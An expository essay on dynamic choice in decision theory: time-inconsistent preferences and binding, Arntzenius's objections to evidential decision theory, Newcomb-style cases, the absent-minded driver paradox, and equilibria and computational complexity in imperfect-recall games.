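If she is sophisticated, she starts with June and reasons backwards. In June, with the money in her account, she would compare 60 with 50 and spend it, so in January taking the money is worth only 30 to her. The extra leave is worth 35, so she asks for that. Strotz called this consistent planning, and described the planner's task as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

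If she is resolute, she takes the money and saves it, which is worth 50. In January nobody could tell her apart from the myopic Ann, since both take the money and sincerely intend to save it.

A myopic chooser can also pay twice to end up where she began, like the agent who swapped a banana for an apple and back again. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second swap, so she refuses the first. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) thinks there is something worrying about a person who can foresee such a switch in her desires, even if nobody profits from it.

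### Paying to lose an option

Now suppose Ann's employer offers, for a fee, to hold the bonus until December. Accepting would be an example of *binding*, which means paying now to remove an option she would otherwise have later. The myopic Ann won't pay, because she thinks she will save the money anyway. The resolute Ann doesn't need to. The sophisticated Ann gets 35 without the arrangement and 50 minus the fee with it, so she will pay up to 15 units. Someone whose preferences never change would have no reason to pay, because she could simply not take the unwanted option.

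Ann can bind herself without removing the option to spend the bonus. She could promise to give a colleague something she values at 11 units if she spends it. In June, spending would then be worth 49 units and saving 50, so she would save and the colleague would get nothing. Ann never pays a penalty that deters her, so it is better than any fee, as long as she can't get out of the promise in June.

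The forum essay *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes such devices as coercion, because they work by making the later self's preferred option worse for her. Its example is someone who sets several alarms, in awkward places, for a self who will want to stay in bed. Ann's case is less one-sided, because her June self also gains from being bound. She gets 50, whereas without the binding a sophisticated January self would have chosen the extra leave, which is worth only 35 in June. June's Ann would get 60 if she had the money and were free to spend it, but a sophisticated January self would not give her that freedom.

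### Is it rational to be resolute?

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is the best-known defence of resolute choice. His case is practical and doesn't require the earlier self to have authority over the later one. The sophisticated Ann ends up with extra leave, worth 35 in both January and June, while the resolute Ann ends up with the long trip, worth 50 at both times. Both of her selves therefore do better if she can keep to a plan, and she doesn't have to spend anything on binding. It seems odd to call a person more rational for lacking an ability that would benefit all her selves.

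The standard reply is that June's Ann has no reason to obey. The money is already in her account and will stay there whatever she does. Saving it can't make January's Ann more trusting, because January is over. She has a free choice between 60 and 50. Schwarz states the general principle behind this reply in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, and Hedden shares it: a person directly controls only her present choice. June's Ann can agree that being the kind of person who saves was useful in January without having to conclude that saving is now the better choice.

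Resoluteness is a distinct way of choosing only if Ann still prefers to spend in June, with the plan fully in mind, and saves anyway. A defender of resoluteness might say that making the plan changes her preference, so that she would now rather keep to her decision than have the weekend away. But a sophisticated Ann would have predicted that change and taken the money too. The disagreement is about whether a good reason for adopting a plan is also a reason for carrying it out. For a choice that comes up only once, I think the burden of proof is on McClennen's side.

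The case changes if the bonus comes every year. Suppose Ann will trust herself with the money next January only if she saves it this June. Spending it now gains her 10 units, but next year she will then take leave worth 70 instead of a trip worth 100, and in June she values that loss of 30 at 15. Losing even one year's trip therefore outweighs the weekend away. The psychologist George Ainslie explains willpower in roughly this way, as a bargain between a person's selves that holds because each lapse makes her less confident that she will resist next time. Ann saves in June because her preferences at that time favour it, so she doesn't need to be resolute.

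This bargain has two weaknesses. If Ann knows which bonus will be her last, she will spend it. That leaves her no trust to protect when the previous bonus arrives, so she will spend that one too, and so on back to the first. The same backward reasoning applies to the hundred gambles of Samuelson's colleague. Distrust can also sustain itself. If Ann is convinced that she would spend next year's bonus whatever she does now, saving this one gains her nothing, so she takes the leave every January and never finds out whether she was right. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* formally models this second problem. Every time-slice in the model correctly predicts what its successors will do and makes its best response, but they all do badly because they don't trust one another.

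### When only information changes

Ann's June self disagrees with her January self because she wants something different. For an evidential decision theorist, the three ways of planning can give different results even when her aims stay the same and she only learns more, although they gave the same result when Ann looked at the detector.

In Arntzenius's example, Mary has to bet on a baseball game between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is sure that the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. She must choose one of them. Beforehand, the expected values are:

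- Yankees: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = $0.70
- Red Sox: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −$0.70

Just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose. If she hears "you will win", whichever team she backs will win. Mary follows EDT, so she values each bet using the probability of each result given that bet. A bet on the Yankees is now worth $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If she hears "you will lose", a bet on the Yankees is worth −$2 and a bet on the Red Sox −$1.

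| | Before the announcement | After "you will win" | After "you will lose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $0.70 | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$0.70 | $2 | −$1 |

Mary backs the Red Sox whichever answer she hears. Over many games, she loses an average of 70 cents per bet, whereas she could have made an average of 70 cents per bet by ignoring the announcements.

The announcements depend on what Mary does, unlike the readings of Ann's detector. She has a 90% chance of hearing "you will win" if she backs the Yankees, and a 10% chance if she backs the Red Sox. Switching to the Red Sox makes her $1 better off after either announcement. But it also makes her 80 percentage points less likely to win, and winning is worth $3 more than losing, so her expected winnings fall by 0.8 × $3 = $2.40. Overall she is $1.40 worse off, which is the gap between the two ex ante values.

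A sophisticated Mary can work this out in advance. She will back the Yankees and expect to gain $0.70 if she doesn't hear the announcement, but back the Red Sox and expect to lose $0.70 if she does. She would therefore pay up to $1.40 to avoid hearing it. At a price of $1, she would expect to lose $0.30 overall and still think it a good deal. A myopic Mary would refuse to pay because she would be sure she was going to back the Yankees, then switch to the Red Sox after hearing the announcement. A resolute Mary would hear the announcement and back the Yankees anyway.

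Ann had no reason to pay to avoid her detector, since at worst she could have ignored it. David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because it recommends acts for the news they bring. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example, Newcomb's problem, where some rival theories agree with EDT about what to do.

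Arntzenius's objection to EDT rests on a principle he calls *Weak Desire Reflection*. If the only thing that will change is that a person updates on new evidence, the value she gives an act now should equal the value she expects to give it later:

Value_now(A) = expected value, now, of Value_later(A)

He supports it by imagining a friend with the same initial beliefs and aims as you. The friend learns something he isn't allowed to share, but he can tell you what to do. Surely you should take his advice, and a better-informed future self is like the friend. Mary can't satisfy the principle, because however likely she thinks she is to hear "you will win", she expects to value the Red Sox bet at $1 more than the Yankees bet, although she now values it at $1.40 less.

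The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. In Arntzenius's version, one box contains $1, the other contains either $10 or nothing, and the predictor is 90% reliable. Before seeing the contents, an EDT agent values taking the uncertain box alone at $9 and taking both at $2. But if she saw the contents, she would value taking both at $1 more than taking the uncertain box alone, whatever it contained.

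A CDT agent satisfies the principle in these two cases because her probabilities for the possible states of the world are the same whichever act she is considering, and they equal the average of her possible later probabilities. So on Arntzenius's account, she backs the Yankees after either announcement and makes 70 cents a game. In a footnote he also assumes that she has no opinion about which bet she will choose. This matters because if she were sure that she would back the Yankees and then heard "you will lose", she would conclude that the Red Sox were going to win, and the Red Sox bet would look $4 better.

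Statistical methods that don't start from a single set of probabilities can face a related problem. Before the data arrive, *minimax regret* selects the rule with the smallest worst-case expected shortfall from the best available choice. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that people may reasonably abandon such a rule once they see the data. For example, the rule can prescribe a treatment that succeeded in 550 of 1,000 people over one that succeeded in 99 of 100.

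### Does Mary do anything wrong?

Arntzenius designed the case to answer a taunt from evidentialists. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem generally end up richer than people who take two, so evidentialists ask the two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In Arntzenius's case, Mary, an evidentialist, ends up poor by betting on baseball.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, make two objections. One is that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on Michael Dummett's work on when it makes sense to believe that one can affect the past. If someone can find out about the earlier event before she acts, and can still act freely, she can act to break the supposed connection. For example, a gambler might back the Yankees when she hears "you will win" and the Red Sox when she hears "you will lose". If the Red Sox are going to win the game, her bet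 will make either announcement false.

Mary never bets like this, so the predictor can always tell her the truth. Still, she is supposed to be free to back either team after the announcement, and it is hard to see how she can believe that while being certain the announcement is correct. But I doubt this rescues EDT, because the predictor doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose each announcement is right 99% of the time, whichever bet she makes and whoever wins. By Bayes' rule, after "you will win" the Yankees bet is worth about $1.00 and the Red Sox bet $1.75. After "you will lose" they are worth −$1.75 and about −$1.00. Mary still switches both times, even though the announcement could now be mistaken.

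Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Bets on the Yankees do better among all bets, but once Mary knows that she will win, she should compare only winning bets, and among those the Red Sox pay $2 and the Yankees $1. Ahmed develops the point in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) with an example about medical check-ups. Most people who go for a check-up turn out to be ill that week, because feeling ill made them go. Someone with dizzy spells shouldn't stay at home just because people who skip the check-up are healthier on average.

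The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out what makes Mary's case strange. She would have heard the other announcement if she had been going to back the other team, whereas a patient would have had the same dizzy spells even if she had decided to stay at home.

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, objects that the reply assumes what it is meant to support. Ahmed judges a choice by its average return among people with the same information, using ordinary conditional probabilities, which amounts to judging it by EDT. Schwarz would rather compare people who differ only in what they control. In Newcomb's problem that means comparing people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and among them the two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer. He admits that he can't justify this method to an evidentialist without begging the question either. If he is right, Mary's losses don't refute EDT, and the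 wealth of one-boxers doesn't support it. Mary would still be willing to pay for ignorance whichever people we compare, because that depends only on her own expectations before the announcement.

### Plans and steps in causal decision theory

CDT agents can also foresee that they will go against their own plans. In another of Arntzenius's cases, from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills every psychopath. He values pressing at 10 if he isn't a psychopath and at −100 if he is, and he values not pressing at 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so by CDT pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. But he also thinks that 90% of people who would press such a button are psychopaths. Once he decides to press, his decision is evidence that he is a psychopath, and the value of pressing falls to −89. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he isn't a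 psychopath, and the value of pressing rises to 10, so he regrets either decision as soon as he makes it.

Arntzenius thinks this is a real fault in standard CDT. He proposes that Johnny keep adjusting his confidence that he will press until neither option looks better, which happens at about 10%. He concedes that this is odd, because the theory then evaluates Johnny's beliefs about what he will do and no longer determines which act is rational.

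Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* examines a case from Ahmed's book in which the agent learns nothing new about the world between two choices. In *Newcomb Insurance*, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing one box or both, but before the opaque box is opened, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 if she is correct and loses $75 otherwise, while the opposite bet wins $75 or loses $25. She is almost certain that the predictor was right.

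| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A CDT agent who compares whole plans rejects both plans that include a bet on "right". Whatever the predictor expected, taking one box and betting "right" is worse than taking two and betting "wrong", and taking two boxes and betting "right" is worse than taking one and betting "wrong". But when she comes to place the bet, she has already chosen her boxes and is confident that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she bets "right". Knowing this, she can reasonably take one box at the start if she is confident that the predictor expected her to, because that gives her $125 and taking two would give her $25.

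So she carries out a plan she would have rejected as a whole. Schwarz doesn't regard this as a mistake, because the better plan differs from hers in both steps and she can change only one step at each time. If we evaluate the plan as a single option, we credit her with control she doesn't have.

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds the option of letting a fair coin decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that the agent will toss the coin but not how it will land. Suppose she can bind herself to a whole plan. She can't settle on taking one box and betting "right", because as soon as she is confident of doing so, taking two boxes and betting "wrong" looks $50 better. The only plan that still looks best once she has settled on it is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". The opaque box is then as likely to be empty as full, so the plan is worth (125 + 25) / 2 = $75.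 If she can't bind herself, she can settle on one box, and she gets $125. So unlike Ann, who would pay to bind her later self, this agent should refuse the chance even if it is free.

This result depends on the version of CDT. Schwarz favours one in which the agent looks for choices that still seem best once she is confident of making them, then takes the best of those. A more permissive version allows any such choice, so she may toss the coin and then bet "wrong", as planned.

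The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, commenting on Schwarz's post, describes a case that is harder to escape. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the sequence, with A following C. A reliable predictor has left empty the box that it expects her to end up with. It has put $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose she picks A, and let x be her probability that the predictor expected her to keep it. If she thinks that otherwise it expected her to swap, then:

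- Keep A: x × 0 + (1 − x) × (−100) = 100x − 100
- Swap for B: x × (100 − 60) + (1 − x) × (0 − 60) = 100x − 60

Swapping is $40 better whatever x is, so a CDT agent pays the $60 to swap. The predictor expected that, and she ends up with an empty box. Whichever box she starts with, she would have been exactly $60 better off picking the other one and keeping it. An EDT agent would keep her first box and lose nothing.

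Schwarz answers that the chooser should never settle on a box at the start, because none of the three boxes still looks best once she expects to end up with it. If she remains undecided and the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end, he thinks she should keep whichever box she gets. If the predictor can foresee it, he agrees that she has to swap, and calls the case "still worrying".

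## Selves who cannot be told apart: the absent-minded driver

Ann spent her bonus because her aims changed, and Mary backed the worse team because of an announcement. The absent-minded driver's aims never change and nothing unexpected happens to him, but he too seems to have a reason to abandon his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver sitting in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. The second exit on the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and has to sleep at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this when he makes his plan.

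If he can't randomise, any plan gives the same instruction at both exits, so no plan will get him home. "Leave" takes him to the disastrous area and "drive on" takes him to the motel, so he plans to drive on.

Later he comes to an exit. His plan takes him past two exits tonight, and he can't tell which one this is, so he gives each a probability of one half. Leaving is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice as much as the motel, so he wants to leave. But if he leaves whenever he sees an exit, he would have left at the first one. This must then be the first exit, where leaving is worth 0, so he should drive on. That returns him to his original plan, and the same reasoning makes him want to leave again.

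Piccione and Rubinstein think two sensible principles conflict here. The first is that the driver should stick to the best plan unless he gets new information or his tastes change. The second is that he should maximise expected value at every moment, given what he then believes.

The driver doesn't need an unusually bad memory, since he might remember every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out whether this is the 16th or the 17th. He can also represent an organisation that has to give the same simple instruction to several agents with the same interests. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, treated two partners at bridge as a single forgetful player.

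### The best plan, and what to believe at an exit

Now let the driver carry a biased coin, which he tosses at each exit he reaches. Write p for the probability that it tells him to drive on. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so at the bar the plan is worth:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3. If he made the trip 900 times with this coin, on average he would leave at the first exit 300 times, get home 200 times and sleep at the motel 400 times, for a total payoff of 1,200.

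The coin helps because it lets him act differently at two exits he can't tell apart. John Isbell proved in 1957 that only absent-minded people can gain by randomising like this. For anyone else, the expected value changes in a straight line as one instruction becomes more likely, so always following one of the instructions is at least as good as mixing them. The driver uses his instruction twice, so his formula contains p² and gives a curve, whose highest point can be in the middle.

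What he should believe at an exit depends on q, the probability with which he expects himself to drive on. Take q = 2/3. In 900 trips he reaches the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. Thirding counts these visits, so it gives the first exit a probability of 900/1,500 = 0.6. Halving counts trips. A third of them include only the first exit. The other two thirds include both, and halving splits their probability evenly between the two exits, so the first exit gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. In general:

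- Thirding: P(first exit) = 1 / (1 + q)
- Halving: P(first exit) = 1 − q/2

Piccione and Rubinstein use the thirding rule for most of their analysis but say that they have no firm view about which is right.

### Recalculating on the road

Whether the driver still likes his coin at an exit also depends on what he thinks his choice there settles.

**This exit only, with thirding.** If he is at the first exit, driving on is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q, and leaving is worth 0. If he is at the second, driving on gets him 1 where leaving would have got him 4, so it costs him 3. Weighting the exits by thirding, driving on beats leaving by:

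[(4 − 3q) − 3q] / (1 + q) = (4 − 6q) / (1 + q)

This is positive if q is below 2/3 and negative if q is above 2/3. So the coin with q = 2/3 is the only one he has no reason to replace when he expects to use it at the other exit too.

**Both exits, with halving.** Every trip includes at least one exit, so seeing an exit doesn't rule out any trip, and halving leaves the probability of each destination as it was at the bar. If his choice determines what he does at both exits, his expected value is again 4p − 3p², and he chooses p = 2/3.

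**This exit and any later one, with thirding.** Suppose he can decide what he does from here on but can't change what he has already done. If he planned on 2/3, he gives the first exit a probability of 0.6, and a new coin is worth:

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

The best probability of continuing is now 1/3, with an expected value of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the planned probability. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit less often, so he should also be more confident that he is at the first. A probability p is optimal given the belief it implies only when (4 − 6p) − 3p = 0, so p = 4/9. Evaluated at the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

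**This exit only, with halving.** Driving on beats leaving by:

(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − (q/2) × 3 = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q²

This is zero at q = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74, as Schwarz (2008) also found in *The Absentminded Driver*. The driver should drive on if he expects to do so with a lower probability than that, and leave if he expects a higher one. In Schwarz's version, a halver who supposes that this is the first exit also thinks the coin less likely to send him on than its bias suggests. When he expects to drive on with probability 0.74, any coin then looks worse to him than simply driving on or simply leaving. So although his preference switches at 0.74, he wouldn't want to toss a coin with that bias. Schwarz's blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* points out that on one interpretation the driver's problem remains unstable even when he can randomise.

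**Both exits, with thirding.** If his choice settles what he does at both exits, it also affects how often he reaches the second, so his belief should change with the coin he is considering. Setting q = p throughout gives:

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

The formula has its maximum at √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. It equals twice the value calculated at the bar, divided by the average number of exits per trip, so the driver is maximising an average over exits when he should care about the total over trips. In 900 trips with the 2/3 coin, he earns 1,200 and sees 1,500 exits. With the 0.53 coin, he earns only about 1,148 but sees only about 1,375 exits, so the average exit he sees is on a trip worth about 1.67 rather than 1.6.

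### Counting the second exit once

The answers differ because the calculations in effect count the same loss a different number of times. Making the coin more likely to land on "drive on" gains 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The best plan balances the gain against the loss, counting each once. A calculation that in effect counts the loss k times balances them when 4 − 3p = 3pk, so p = 4 / (3 + 3k). The table gives each answer with its k, including one combination not worked out above.

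| What the choice settles | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| This exit only | 2/3 (loss counted once) | about 0.74 (0.8 times) |
| This exit and any later one, belief held fixed | 4/9 (twice) | 1/2 (1.67 times) |
| Both exits, belief changing with the coin | about 0.53 (1.53 times) | 2/3 (once) |

Thirding gives the second exit its full weight in the driver's beliefs, which is correct if he considers one exit at a time. But if he also looks ahead from the first exit to the second, he counts the loss from driving past the second exit twice, so he exits too readily. Halving gives the second exit less weight. That does no harm if his choice covers the whole trip, since halving then counts each trip once. If his choice covers only the present exit, he gives the loss at the second exit too little weight and drives on too readily.

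A CDT driver treats his choice as settling only what he does at this exit, so he needs thirding to recover the best plan, while an EDT driver treats it as settling what he does at both and so needs halving. This doesn't show which combination of decision theory and credence rule is correct. It also assumes that the plan made at the bar is the right standard, and someone could deny that if they think the driver learns something relevant at an exit.

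### Who controls the other exit?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, say that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. On their view, the driver at an exit can decide only what he does there, but he knows that he follows the same reasoning at the other exit. They therefore look for a coin that is best to use at this exit given that he also uses it at the other, and with thirding beliefs only 2/3 qualifies. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) gives a similar diagnosis with a somewhat different argument, and concludes that the driver only appears to have a reason to abandon his plan.

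Even if the driver keeps to the plan, its value to him rises from 4/3 at the bar to 8/5 at an exit, given thirding beliefs. So at the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but he would refuse it as soon as he saw an exit, even though he was always certain to see one. The computer scientists Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern call this the expectation paradox.

*The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann and his co-authors, explains such shifts with a lottery ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 if the passenger's journey ends at a certain place. A quarter of journeys end there, and half end before the second of two points that she can't tell apart. A single ticket bought at the start is worth 0.25 × 100 − 30 = −$5, while a ticket bought at the second point is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = $20. If she buys one at each point she reaches, she expects to make −5 + 0.5 ×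 20 = $5. She can reasonably refuse a single ticket at the start and still buy one at each point, because those are different purchases. Similarly, the driver's good trips all include two exits, so the chance that a given exit is on a good trip is higher than the chance that a given trip is good. This raises his valuation but gives him no reason to change coins.

Schwarz disagrees. At the bar a fair coin is worth 5/4, but at an exit a thirder who expects to use the same coin at both exits values it at 5/3. Someone could profit by buying the coin from him at the bar and selling it back to him on the road. A halver who treats his choice as covering both exits values every coin on the road as he did at the bar, and Schwarz takes this as a reason to be a halver. This is an advantage, but thirders can raise a similar objection to halvers. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a halver who considers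 each bet separately will lose money on average if someone offers him the same bet at every exit, a problem that also arises for Sleeping Beauty.

Schwarz has a better objection to Aumann and colleagues' solution. If the driver is sure that he uses the 2/3 coin at the other exit, then at this one every coin has an expected value of 8/5, and so does leaving without tossing a coin. He therefore has no reason to replace the 2/3 coin or to choose it, so it is unclear why he should be sure that he chooses it at the other exit.

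The solution also requires a coin. Without one, a driver who takes his behaviour at the other exit as fixed wants to leave if he expects to drive on there, and to drive on if he expects to leave. Aumann and colleagues found the version without a coin uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that the paradox is strongest in this version, because a rational agent always chooses from the options he actually has. An EDT driver has no trouble without a coin, because driving on at both exits is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0, whichever belief rule he uses.

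Itzhak Gilboa removes the absent-mindedness by treating the driver as two agents, either of whom may come to the first exit. If both must drive on with the same probability, the only equilibrium is 2/3. Without that restriction, there is another equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. They get home if the one who drives on arrives first and end up in the disastrous area otherwise, for an average payoff of 2. No plan the driver could make at the bar is worth that much, which suggests that the game gives him an ability he lacks.

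### Can he change his mind about later exits?

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, considers what a person can change partway through a plan. In his example, a woman can take 3 immediately or play a game. If she plays, she sees a random draw, which is equally likely to be "left" or "right", and can then stop and take 2. If she goes on, she forgets the draw and has to guess it. A correct guess is worth 5 if the draw was "left" and 6 if it was "right", and a wrong guess is worth nothing. Her best plan is to play, stop after "left", go on after "right" and guess "right". Its expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.

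If she sees "left", she will wish that she could go on and guess "left", since 5 is more than 2. By the usual test, her plan is therefore inconsistent. Battigalli thinks this is the wrong test, because when the time comes to guess, she will have forgotten the draw. She will assume that she followed her plan, guess "right" and get nothing. So he lets her change her present act and anything she does in situations the plan would never have led to, but not what she will do later in situations the plan could lead to. Every best plan passes this weaker test.

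Piccione and Rubinstein reply that someone may be able to pass on an order without the information behind it. A field officer might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them to fire. Likewise, the woman might forget the draw but remember "guess left". This seems right, so the description of a case has to specify what a later self can remember about a change of plan as well as about the world.

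Aumann and colleagues had challenged Piccione and Rubinstein to produce an explicit scenario with a paradox in it. Piccione and Rubinstein replied with one in which the driver really does control what he does at later exits. At each exit he runs a program that calculates the rational coin. A message on the screen then lets him type Y to accept the program's answer, or N to replace the program with one that makes him drive on with a stated probability at this exit and any later one.

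Suppose the program recommends driving on with probability 2/3, the message offers 1/3 instead, and the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier exit. Typing N is worth 1.8 and typing Y is worth 1.6, so he should reject the recommendation even though he accepts the program as rational. The only recommendation he would never want to reject is to drive on with probability 4/9. Barton Lipman describes an approach that gives the same answer. In it, the driver assumes he will follow any new plan from now on.

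An evidential decision theorist can say that the driver reasons inconsistently about his own choices. He assumes that he typed Y at the first exit for the same reasons that now lead him to type N. But if those reasons lead to N, they would have led to N at the first exit, and he would never have seen the message again. He must therefore be at the first exit now, where typing N is worth 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, less than the 4/3 from typing Y. This reply answers the example if his choices must match. It is weaker if he could change his mind for no reason, because his earlier choice would then tell him little about the present one.

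Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to the best plan at the bar "obviously the normative rule", but they are still unsure how to resolve the conflict. They agree with Lipman that there is no single correct model of how someone with imperfect recall sees the situation. Aumann and colleagues had called control over a later exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask whether it is any less mysterious for the driver to think that he can infer nothing from his present choice about what he will do in identical circumstances later.

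### Plans that no single self can improve

The *multiselves approach* treats one person as several players with the same payoffs. In its usual form, which goes back to Strotz, each information set gets its own player, who takes the other players' behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein modify it for absent-minded people by also separating the selves within an information set. When the driver considers leaving at the exit he has reached, he assumes that his "twin" at the other exit keeps to the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that under every plan that is best beforehand, no self can expect to gain by departing from the plan alone.

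In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues studied two versions of the idea for one-player games. Both are tests of whether the player would want to depart from a given policy at any information set she might reach by following it.

- A *CDT equilibrium* is a policy from which she can't gain by changing her act at the present point only. She keeps to the policy at every other point, including other points in the same information set, and uses thirding.
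- An *EDT equilibrium* is a policy from which she can't gain by changing what she does at every point in the present information set. She keeps to the policy in all other information sets and uses double halving.

Every policy with the best ex ante expected value is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The first claim holds because, with double halving, changing the instruction for one information set looks like an improvement exactly when it raises the ex ante value, and no change can raise the ex ante value of the best policy.

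The other step uses the slope of the ex ante value. When a player makes an act slightly more likely throughout an information set, her ex ante value changes at a rate equal to the act's CDT value, with thirding, multiplied by the expected number of visits to the set. For the driver, multiplying (4 − 6q) / (1 + q) by his 1 + q expected visits gives 4 − 6q, the slope of the curve he drew at the bar. So if a CDT player could gain by changing one act, an EDT player could gain by shifting slightly in the same direction everywhere in that set. Therefore, if an EDT player can't improve a policy, a CDT player can't either.

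Neither step works in reverse. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a person forgets her first move and then has to match it. Suppose Ann locks some money in one of two safes on Monday. By Tuesday she has forgotten which, and she can open only one.

| | Opens the left safe | Opens the right safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the left safe** | $10 | $0 |
| **Used the right safe** | $0 | $20 |

If Ann's policy is to use the left safe and open the left safe, neither self can improve on it alone. Monday's Ann would get nothing by using the right safe, because Tuesday's Ann will open the left one. Tuesday's Ann would get nothing by opening the right safe, because the money is in the left one. The policy is therefore an equilibrium for both CDT and EDT, but it pays only half as much as the best policy. Neither self is selfish or mistaken about the other, but to do better they would have to change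 both instructions, and each can change only one. Ann could solve the problem by choosing the whole policy beforehand, or by reasoning as a team in Gold's sense.

An example from Tewolde and colleagues shows that EDT avoids some pitfalls of CDT. A player chooses between L, C and R, possibly twice without knowing it, and may then choose between X and Y. If she chooses L, R, X and Y with probabilities l, r, x and y, her ex ante expected value is 5lrx + ry.

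| Policy | Ex ante value | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

Under the policy in the top row, changing one act can't help a CDT player, because she needs L at one point and R at the other to get the 5. An EDT player can toss a fair coin at both points instead and expect 1.25 on average. But EDT doesn't help a player who always chooses R and then Y. To do better, she would have to mix L with R and also replace Y with X, and those instructions belong to different information sets.

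Battigalli's game also has a plan that the woman can't improve by changing her choice at any one point, even though a better plan exists. If she plans to go on after "left", stop after "right" and guess "left", her expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, while the best plan is worth 4.

A single player always has an equilibrium, because some policy has the highest ex ante value. With several forgetful players, the usual kind of equilibrium may not exist. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the modified multiselves approach to such games and defines four kinds of equilibrium, from weaker to stricter, that exist in every finite game. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass) instead has players commit to their strategies before the game starts, and requires those strategies to be optimal even in situations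 the players don't expect to reach.

Even if a self controls only some of the decisions, its choice can be judged by ex ante expected value, which is calculated before the first decision. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends this for teams and AI agents. In that paper, an EDT agent controls one information set and a CDT agent controls one decision point, but both assess a change by its effect on ex ante expected value. This also avoids a problem with interim values, which the agent calculates by dividing by how often it expects to be in its present situation. The result is undefined if its policy never leads there.

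### How hard it is to find the best plan

The driver can find his best plan with a line of algebra, but larger problems are much harder. With perfect recall, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the decision tree. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that with imperfect recall the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient general method for it would also give efficient methods for a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

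Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected value is NP-hard, even for trees three moves deep with a single information set. It is also NP-hard for some trees without absent-mindedness. The difficulty arises because, with imperfect recall, the ex ante value can be almost any polynomial, including one with many separate peaks. A method that only moves to higher values can therefore stop at a low peak.

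CDT equilibria are easier to find, because they are exactly the policies for which no small change raises the ex ante value, to a first approximation. A computer can search for one by repeatedly making small changes that raise this value. Finding one to high precision is still hard in the worst case, though probably not NP-hard. CDT equilibria are therefore a realistic target for a decider with limited computing power, whether or not CDT is the right theory of choice.

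In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of benchmarks for these problems and tested several algorithms on 61 of them. Some of the problems are random, and some involve an AI agent that can't tell a test from real use. Others resemble a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every shot that missed, as a medical system might have to forget the records of unsuitable blood donors.

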